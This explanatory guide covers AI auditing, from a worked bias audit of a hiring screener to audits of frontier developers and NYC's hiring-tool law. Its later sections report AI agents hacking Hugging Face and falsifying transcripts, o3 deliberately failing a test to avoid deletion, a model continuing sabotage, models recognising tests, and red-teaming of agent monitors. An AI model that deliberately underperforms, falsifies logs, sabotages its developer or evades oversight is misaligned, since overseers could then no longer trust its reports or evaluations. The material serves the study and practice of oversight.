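Bogen compared two audits of companies that assess job candidates, which handled this differently. HireVue, which sold video interview assessments, hired the audit firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. pymetrics, which screened candidates for other companies, paid academic researchers before they delivered any results, through a grant to their university. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings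 except to protect proprietary information, and the researchers published both the contract and the budget. Other scholars still saw a conflict of interest, but the lender could easily copy these terms.

Next the firm sets the **scope**. It could audit the vendor's standard product, which would be easier because the vendor already has the paperwork, or the screener as the lender uses it, with the lender's own settings and cut-off. It chooses version 4.1 as the lender has configured it, because results for the standard product might not hold for the lender's applicants. The audit will cover all of last year's applications.

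The **criteria** have to define what counts as being selected. Lam and colleagues require the company to justify its definition, which could be getting an interview or getting the job. The firm chooses being shortlisted, because recruiters also influence who gets hired. It then sets two criteria: the shortlisting rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men, and any gap must not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The common mistake is to leave these decisions until the data arrive.

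The 80% line, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Its legal status is now uncertain. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

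National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the EEOC's plan does not itself change the law. A law firm's note, NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, describes the practical effect of OPM's rule on private employers as limited. Even so, the auditor should write the 80% figure into the criteria, because a criterion that only cites "the federal guidelines" could soon refer to guidelines that no longer exist.

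To **map the system**, the firm follows one application from start to finish. The applicant uploads a CV, the vendor's software extracts the qualifications and job history, the model scores them, the lender's cut-off determines the shortlist, and a recruiter opens the files. The firm records who controls each stage and asks who is accountable for bias. Lam and colleagues require that person to have real influence over changes to the product.

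The firm also has to choose whom to interview. If it talks only to managers, it may learn the official process but not how the work is actually done. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact those on the first page. If the lender's recruiters rarely look past that page, candidates at the bottom of the shortlist have little chance of being contacted, so the firm should also calculate selection rates for the first page.

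When **planning the tests**, the firm can choose to run its own or to check those the lender or vendor has already run. The pymetrics researchers checked the company's tests. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule before delivering it to a client. The researchers examined whether the company had implemented the test correctly and whether any assumptions about the data could make the test's results wrong.

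Lam and colleagues also prefer checking, because it is more efficient for companies with many systems and auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. With only one screener and 2,000 applications, the firm can redo the full calculation, so it has little reason to rely on the vendor's.

The firm should also list its comparisons in advance instead of searching the results for a gap. If it makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm even when the screener treats everyone alike.

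### Collecting the evidence

The firm can use either the screener's raw log or a summary as evidence. A summary is easier to read, but the lender may have left out withdrawn or duplicate applications, which could change the rates. The firm chooses the log, picks 60 entries at random and compares them with the original CVs and the emails to applicants. Lam and colleagues also suggest watching staff rerun a calculation.

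Some evidence will be missing. Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,000 said they were men, 800 said they were women and 200 did not say. Suppose the screener shortlisted 50 of those 200. If those 50 were all men and the other 150 were all women, the impact ratio calculated below would fall from 0.80 to 0.61. If the 50 were all women and the 150 all men, the screener would have shortlisted women at a higher rate than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the report should mention the missing answers and the range of possible ratios.

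In the US, much of this data exists because the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep records. In June 2026 the federal office that reviews regulations renewed its approval of that data collection until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advised federal contractors to keep asking applicants to self-identify. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, auditors may have fewer records to work with.

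### Calculating the impact ratio

The screener shortlisted 300 of the 1,000 men and 192 of the 800 women. **Testing** begins with the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = (192 ÷ 800) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

This barely meets the first criterion. With one fewer woman on the shortlist, the ratio would have been 0.796 and the screener would have failed.

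The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so the firm also calculates *z*, the gap measured in standard errors:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together, 492 ÷ 1,800 or about 0.273. The standard error is 0.0211, so z is 0.06 ÷ 0.0211, or about 2.84. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the screener treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, so the screener fails the second criterion.

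Small groups can produce the opposite result. Suppose 20 of the women belong to one ethnic minority and the screener shortlisted 3 of them. The table compares these 20 women with the men, and shows what the result would have been if the firm had counted hires instead of shortlist places.

| Comparison | Men | Other group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, shortlisted | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 192 of 800 (24%) | 0.80 | 2.84 |
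| Small group, shortlisted | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Women, hired | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 19 of 800 (2.4%) | 0.63 | 1.72 |

The ratio of 0.50 is low, but it would have been 0.83 with two more of the 20 women on the shortlist. If each woman had the same 30% chance as the men, the screener would still shortlist three or fewer about 11% of the time. Twenty applicants are too few to tell whether the screener is fair to this group, so the low z is not evidence that it is. The firm could combine several years of data, provided the screener had not changed much.

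*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, in that failing it suggests discrimination may be occurring but does not prove it. Passing it doesn't settle the legal question either. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) distinguishes the rule from disparate impact, the US legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group.

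Totals can also mislead when they combine different jobs. The lender's figures might break down like this:

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 200 of 500 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| Branch | 100 of 500 (20%) | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |

In that case, the screener shortlisted men and women at the same rate for each type of job. The overall gap arose because a larger share of the women applied for branch jobs, where the lender shortlisted a smaller share of applicants. Overall rates can also be equal when the screener treats men and women unequally within each type. The firm should therefore repeat the calculation for groups of similar jobs, since each of the 60 jobs attracted only about 33 applicants, too few to analyse separately.

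### What the ratio and z leave out

Neither figure measures whether shortlisted applicants can do the job, as the earlier example of a screener that picks by lottery showed. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the question to ask about any screening device under civil rights law. Burrows chaired the EEOC and opposes the Trump administration's attack on disparate-impact law.

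The lender could compare the screener's scores with managers' ratings of the new staff after a year. With only 60 hires, though, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.5, so the tool could be anywhere from nearly useless to good. As with refused borrowers, the lender would also learn nothing about how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that group rates cannot explain an individual rejection. A paired test can help. The firm submits the same CV twice, changing only the name from David to Sarah, and checks whether the score changes.

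### What 300 clean tests can rule out

The firm also wants to know whether the screener correctly reads unusual CVs, such as those with two columns, foreign degrees or long career breaks. It draws 300 at random from a large collection of such CVs and compares what the software extracted from each one with the CV itself. Suppose it finds no failures.

If the screener passes all 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, by the same rule used for a sample of files. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *f* at which the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests, (1 − *f*)^300, is 0.05, which gives an *f* of about 0.0099. At that rate, the screener would misread about 20 of every 2,000 unusual CVs. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The firm would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower it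 to 0.1%.

The usual mistake here is to count tests as independent when they are not. If the firm makes 300 copies of one CV and changes only the name, it learns a lot about how names affect the results but almost nothing about how page layouts do.

### Three ways to spoil a result

**Updates.** The lender, like the vendor, can change the system after the tests, for example by moving the cut-off. If the screener runs on another company's language model, that company could also change the model without telling the lender. The firm should record the versions and settings it tested, and check just before signing the report that they are still in use.

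The vendor may offer test results from applicants to all its customers, and these may be unrepresentative. If most of those customers are software companies, the results are poor evidence about people applying to work in a bank branch. Lam and colleagues require the company to define and describe the dataset behind the analysis so that the auditor can judge whether it is suitable.

**A specially prepared system.** The vendor could give the firm a test copy with safer settings than the one the lender uses. To detect this, the firm can run a random sample of last year's applications through the test copy and compare the scores with those in the log. With the lender's consent, it can also submit invented CVs through the ordinary application page without telling the vendor. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could study their published criteria to game an audit, though in 2024 they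 saw no immediate cause for concern.

### From findings to an opinion

**Weighing the findings** means deciding which ones matter, based on how much harm each could do, how many people it affects and how strong the evidence is. Suppose the gap between men and women remains when the firm compares similar jobs. Had the screener shortlisted women at the men's rate, another 48 women would have made the shortlist, which is serious for a lender that hires 60 people a year. The result for the group of 20 is uncertain, so the firm should report it as an open question. The clean CV tests don't offset the gap, because they measure something else.

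In **drafting the opinion**, the firm has to choose how to express a mixed result. Financial auditors have four standard opinions: a clean one, a qualified one for a limited problem, an adverse one when the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a disclaimer when the auditor can't reach a conclusion. According to Lam and colleagues, AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent. They want the report to state whether the system met each criterion, along with the overall outcome and a formal opinion. For the lender, the opinion might read:

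"In our opinion, version 4.1 met the 80% criterion for men and women last year but not the statistical significance criterion. We could not reach a conclusion about groups of fewer than 50 applicants."

Writing only "passed the four-fifths test" would be accurate but misleading. The lender may check the draft for factual errors before publication but should not be able to soften the conclusion.

### Repair and follow-up

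**Remediation** is the lender's job. It could ask the vendor to retrain the model, remove an input that disadvantages women, or stop using the screener. It can't set a lower cut-off for women, because since 1991 US federal law has barred employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. The audit firm should explain the fault but let others design the repair, or it will end up auditing its own work.

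The firm should test the repair on fresh CVs, because the vendor may have tuned the model to the ones that exposed the problem. Reusing the old CVs is a common mistake. The researchers who audited pymetrics gave the company a chance to update its system before they published. Early notice like this speeds up repairs, but the audit report should still include the original finding, because the screener had already affected last year's applicants.

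At the **follow-up**, the firm confirms that the repair is in use and agrees with the lender on what should lead to another audit. A fixed date alone is not enough, because the screener can drift, meaning that its behaviour or its applicants change over time. A lender can monitor its applicants with the population stability index, a measure that credit-risk staff have long used:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

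The firm divides the screener's scores into bands and calculates the population stability index, Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ), where eᵢ is the share of applicants in band *i* at the time of the audit and aᵢ is the share now. If the low, middle and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants last year and hold 25%, 30% and 45% now, the index is about 0.38. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index does not measure bias, so the lender should also keep calculating the impact ratio.

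It should do so over a full year. With a quarter of the applicants and the same selection rates, z would be half as large, about 1.42, so the lender could find no significant gap in any of the four quarters even though the gap for the year was significant. The cut-offs in the next table are illustrative.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New version of the screener or of a model it relies on | Rerun a sample of last year's applications, and repeat the full audit if more than 5% of shortlisting decisions change |
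| New cut-off or settings | Recalculate the impact ratio and z before the change takes effect |
| New type of job, or a new country | Extend the scope and test the new applications |
| Stability index above 0.25 | Check whether the test data still resemble the applicants |
| Impact ratio below 0.80 over 12 months | Repeat the bias audit |
| Confirmed complaint about a misread CV | Test similar CVs, and repeat the reading tests if others fail |

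### A framework for reviewing the whole system

An audit of one year's shortlists can reveal a gap, but not how the lender came to rely on the screener. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a broader review. They call it assurance and reserve "audit" for a narrower check of a system's results, usually after its launch. Their review also examines how people built and managed the system, and it aims to help them improve it. They wanted a method that:

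- covers both process and outcomes
- includes every stage of a system's life and everyone involved
- gives clear instructions
- leads to concrete recommendations
- has evidence that it works in practice

The framework has four components: a matrix of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a scoring guide called a maturity matrix, and a report template. The reviewer first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. They then interview these people about each stage, from the original business case to monitoring, and collect the data, code, models and documents.

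The scoring guide covers 41 topics in five stages. The reviewer scores each topic from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading), once for process and once for outcomes. On monitoring, for example, a lender with no working system would score 1 for outcomes. To score 4, it would need automatic alerts that staff use regularly, as well as regular interviews with users and affected people.

The reviewer then gives each stage a grade:

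| Grade | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to evaluate | The reviewer could not score a topic |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one score is 1 |
| 3 | Meets the baseline but not best practice | The lowest score is 2 |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every score is 3 or 4 |

The whole system gets the grade of its weakest stage, so a single 1 among 82 scores limits it to a grade of 2. This stops a lender from using excellent paperwork to make up for an unmonitored screener. But a lender with one poor score gets the same overall grade as a lender with 40 poor scores, so readers need to see the stage grades and individual scores too.

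Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents at a large company and a system that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people. At the company, they heard that managers had pushed the project through to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

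These findings are useful, and calculating impact ratios would not have revealed them. But the test was small, and the researchers used what they learned from the first system to design the scoring guide. They also collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the half of the guide that scores outcomes remains largely untested. They describe the evidence as exploratory.

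Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a short presentation. Most thought the framework was sound, though one found it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

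Both reviews were harder because some of the people who had made early decisions had left, and others no longer remembered them clearly. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little money for assurance may benefit most from spending it at the start, while still deciding whether to build the system. For the lender, which buys its AI, that would be before it signs the vendor contract.

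## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

The lender's chatbot probably runs on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lender's auditor can't inspect that company's records, so someone else has to audit the developer. Recent laws and proposals would have the developer's auditor examine the company's safety practices as well as its products.

### Why a product test is not enough

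Developers use their most capable models internally before they release them, and never release some of them. The main model behind the July hack of Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model, so a test of the company's products would not have covered it.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model may refuse to help with cyberattacks in every test, but a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can retrain it to comply. The refusals therefore offer little protection unless the company's servers are secure. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, including who can approve a release after a bad test result.

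METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has tried a review of this kind. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The companies also disclosed how they used and monitored AI internally, but they decided which of their confidential information METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases.

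A company is also harder to judge than a model. Two auditors can run the same test on a model and compare scores, but good governance has no equivalent score. Auditors often have to check whether the company followed its own rules, and Illinois has based its law largely on that check.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed transparency duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit.

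The audit duty covers a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company is covered. The duty does not apply to the lender, however heavily it relies on AI.

The duties start in stages:

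- **1 January 2027:** The act takes effect. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, renew it yearly and pay a share of the agency's costs.
- **1 January 2028:** Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the yearly audits begin. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies.
- **1 January 2029:** The agency's first annual report is due.

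The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally, but the company decides what to write about each. A developer that carefully follows weak rules could therefore get a better audit report than one that sometimes breaks strict rules.

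Vague rules will also cause trouble, because an Illinois auditor would have to choose an interpretation when the wording is ambiguous, as it was in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. The report must also explain any material deviation from the rules. That could push developers to write clearer rules or to promise less.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent yet.

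**Access.** The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This caution has some basis, as METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

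The audit report must cover the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, conflicts of interest, the developer's internal controls and any recommendations. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

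If state officials ask for the report, the act lets the developer give them a redacted one. This limit is strange because another provision exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some.

**Penalties.** A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, and the largest developers would hardly notice it. Only the attorney general can sue. The act doesn't penalise a company for a bad audit report alone or require it to adopt the auditor's recommendations. That omission matters because the Belfer Center found that companies seldom respond publicly to evaluators.

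In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the act as part of a move from disclosure to independent verification. The first audits are more than a year away, so no one can yet say how well the verification works.

### Three other approaches

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It calls for external auditors but does not define them, so a company could perhaps use a consultancy that also advises it on safety. The accord also does not specify what the auditor must see or who gets the results. An audit under it could be as thorough as one in Illinois or much less so, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

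The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own testing, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These evaluations cover a model and don't amount to a yearly audit of the company.

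California may go further than either. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), co-sponsored by the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI. The bill would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and more of the development process. The bill would let state officials stop a training run in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

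An auditor based inside the company could raise a concern while a model is still in training, whereas one who visits once a year may arrive months after the decision to release it. But auditors who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share its views.

The bill's wording will probably change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the text and strongly supports it, expects the legislature to fix technical problems (*RTFB*, 2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law could also override parts of the bill.

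| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders examine |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The company's compliance with the act and its own framework, every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Undefined |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to legal duties | Models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| California's ASSURE Act | Bill, introduced on 7 December | The company's safety, from inside |

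### Four levels of assurance

None of these schemes settles how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate this. Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, the AALs depend mainly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

| Level | What it requires | What a reader can rely on | Feasible now? |
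|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examination of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Findings about those systems, if the company's information is right | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | Findings about the company too, though it could still mislead the auditor | Yes, as a near-term goal |
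| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and coverage of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Stronger findings, but no guarantee against serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out deception that would materially change the conclusion | Findings that hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | No |

A developer might claim that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before using it internally. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the test results and try the model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the testers and compare the test dates with records of when staff first used the model. Neither check would necessarily reveal a second model that the company had never mentioned. To rule that out, an auditor might have to account for how all of the company's chips had been used.

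Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art. They define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best. This avoids a fixed computing threshold, but someone has to keep the comparison up to date. The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. Its rules on access and internal controls look closest to AAL-2, but it doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test a model.

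The proposal also matches the timing of reviews to how quickly their findings go out of date. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily. Illinois, by contrast, requires only a yearly audit.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent example of outside scrutiny is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The investigators tried to find out what the agents had done and why. It was not an audit in the strict sense, because they had no criteria to judge OpenAI against.

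Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered their use of AI for the analysis, which they estimated would cost about $400,000 at public prices. That figure excludes staff time and is more than twice the $150,000 assumed earlier for a full audit of a lending model.

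OpenAI gave outside investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and let them talk to its staff. The investigators concluded that most agents joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer worked, which they could not have established without this access. Greenblatt (2026) called the access "an excellent precedent".

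The investigation had substantial limits. OpenAI set the dates, and most of the work covered only the week of 7 to 13 July. Under the agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the planned repairs. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out. The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and nobody outside the company has investigated that episode, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

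OpenAI could redact confidential information. METR handled this well by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers still have to trust METR on that, but they at least know that METR saw what was removed.

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small ways. Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they left much of the reading to AI. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had misled them. An auditor in that position should take logs from a system the agents can't alter, and have people or an unrelated model check a sample of the AI's reading.

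An Illinois auditor would have some advantages over METR. The act entitles the auditor to whatever the work reasonably requires, and the developer can't limit a compliance audit to a week of its choosing. But the auditor might not arrive until months after an incident, and would examine whether OpenAI had followed its framework, a narrower question than why its agents behaved as they did.

### Models that suspect a test

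Auditors of frontier models can no longer assume, as they can with a CV screener, that the software doesn't know it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran alignment tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to check whether it pursued the goals its developer intended. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

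Tests used to be harder for models to recognize. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described scenarios for AISI in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Four earlier models could not reliably tell these scenarios from real use.

A model could behave well only when it suspects a test, and there is some evidence that models adjust their answers when they do. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. Tests may therefore understate a model's abilities as well as make its conduct look better than it is.

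The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use. A model that voiced the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work would have no useful way to tell tests from real use. The auditor also needs the rate in real use, because the difference between the two rates matters more than either one.

Even so, the auditor can conclude much less from the tests. By the rule used earlier for the unusual CVs, 300 clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. If the model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 12 remain in which it didn't. If the auditor can rely only on those 12, the upper limit rises to about 22%. Getting back to 1% would take around 7,500 tests, and even then the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

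Better access can help. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need to see inside a model to detect suspicion that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Evaluators could also alter the model's internal signals to weaken that suspicion and see whether its behavior changes. These methods are still developing, and written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

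### What an auditor can still conclude

Bad results are informative whether or not the model suspected a test. In an earlier round of UK AISI's tests, which started the model partway through an act of sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7's result is weaker evidence, and UK AISI itself advised caution, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

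Much of a company audit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. An auditor can use records to check whether the company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and whether a former employee can still reach the model weights. The auditor can also attack the safeguards. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

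Auditors can also use records of real use as a check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release can no longer be the main means of control, and that gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling should be given more weight. An auditor can examine how well a developer does each of these.

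| Claim | Best evidence | How much a suspicious model weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its framework | Dated records and staff interviews | Hardly at all |
| Intruders can't easily steal the model | Attempted break-ins | Hardly at all |
| The company's monitors catch misbehaving agents | Attacks that the auditor plants | Somewhat, if the monitor is also an AI model |
| The model can't do a dangerous task | Capability tests | Considerably, since it may underperform on purpose |
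| The model won't sabotage its developer | Simulated opportunities to do so | Most of all |

The opinion should state these claims separately. For the 300 tests above, an auditor might write: "The developer followed its framework in all material respects. The model attempted no sabotage in 300 simulated tasks, but in 288 of them it considered that it might be in a test. We give no opinion on how it would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested."

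## Enforcing the duty and finding out whether it works

Illinois's audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028, so the evidence on how audit mandates work in practice comes from older laws. New York City has enforced its audit requirement for automated hiring tools since July 2023, and large online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since 2024.

### New York City's Local Law 144

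Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties:

- hire an independent auditor each year to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity
- post a summary of the latest results on a website
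- tell candidates about the tool, what it assesses and how to ask for an alternative

None of these duties sets a minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.55 and go on using the tool.

The definition is also narrow. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Suppose the lender gives its CV screener's score 30% of the weight, and work experience and a recruiter's rating 35% each. The law would not cover the screener, even though its score will often determine who makes the shortlist.

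The rules leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. An auditor may also use data that the vendor has collected from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's own worked example appears to merge all of this data without separating it by job or even by employer.

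### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the audits and notices as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons:

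| Reason | Lawful? | How a regulator could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | Yes | Vendors' customer lists |
| It uses one but gives another criterion at least as much weight | Yes | Its scoring rules and a sample of decisions |
| It uses a covered tool and never had an audit | No | The same records |
| It posted the audit where applicants won't find it | Probably not, since the summary must be conspicuous | A link in a public register |

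An outsider has none of this evidence. The employer decides whether the law applies to it, so an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." The employer's discretion may also explain the good ratios. An employer whose tool scored 0.6 could stop using it, reduce its weight until the law no longer applied, or keep the audit private. The 18 published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

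For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and others working under the law. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law failed to create an effective audit regime, partly because an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

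### The city's checks and the Comptroller's

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 might not be violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a difference.

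The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Complaints could not make up for these weak checks. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% did not reach the department, and applicants can't complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned.

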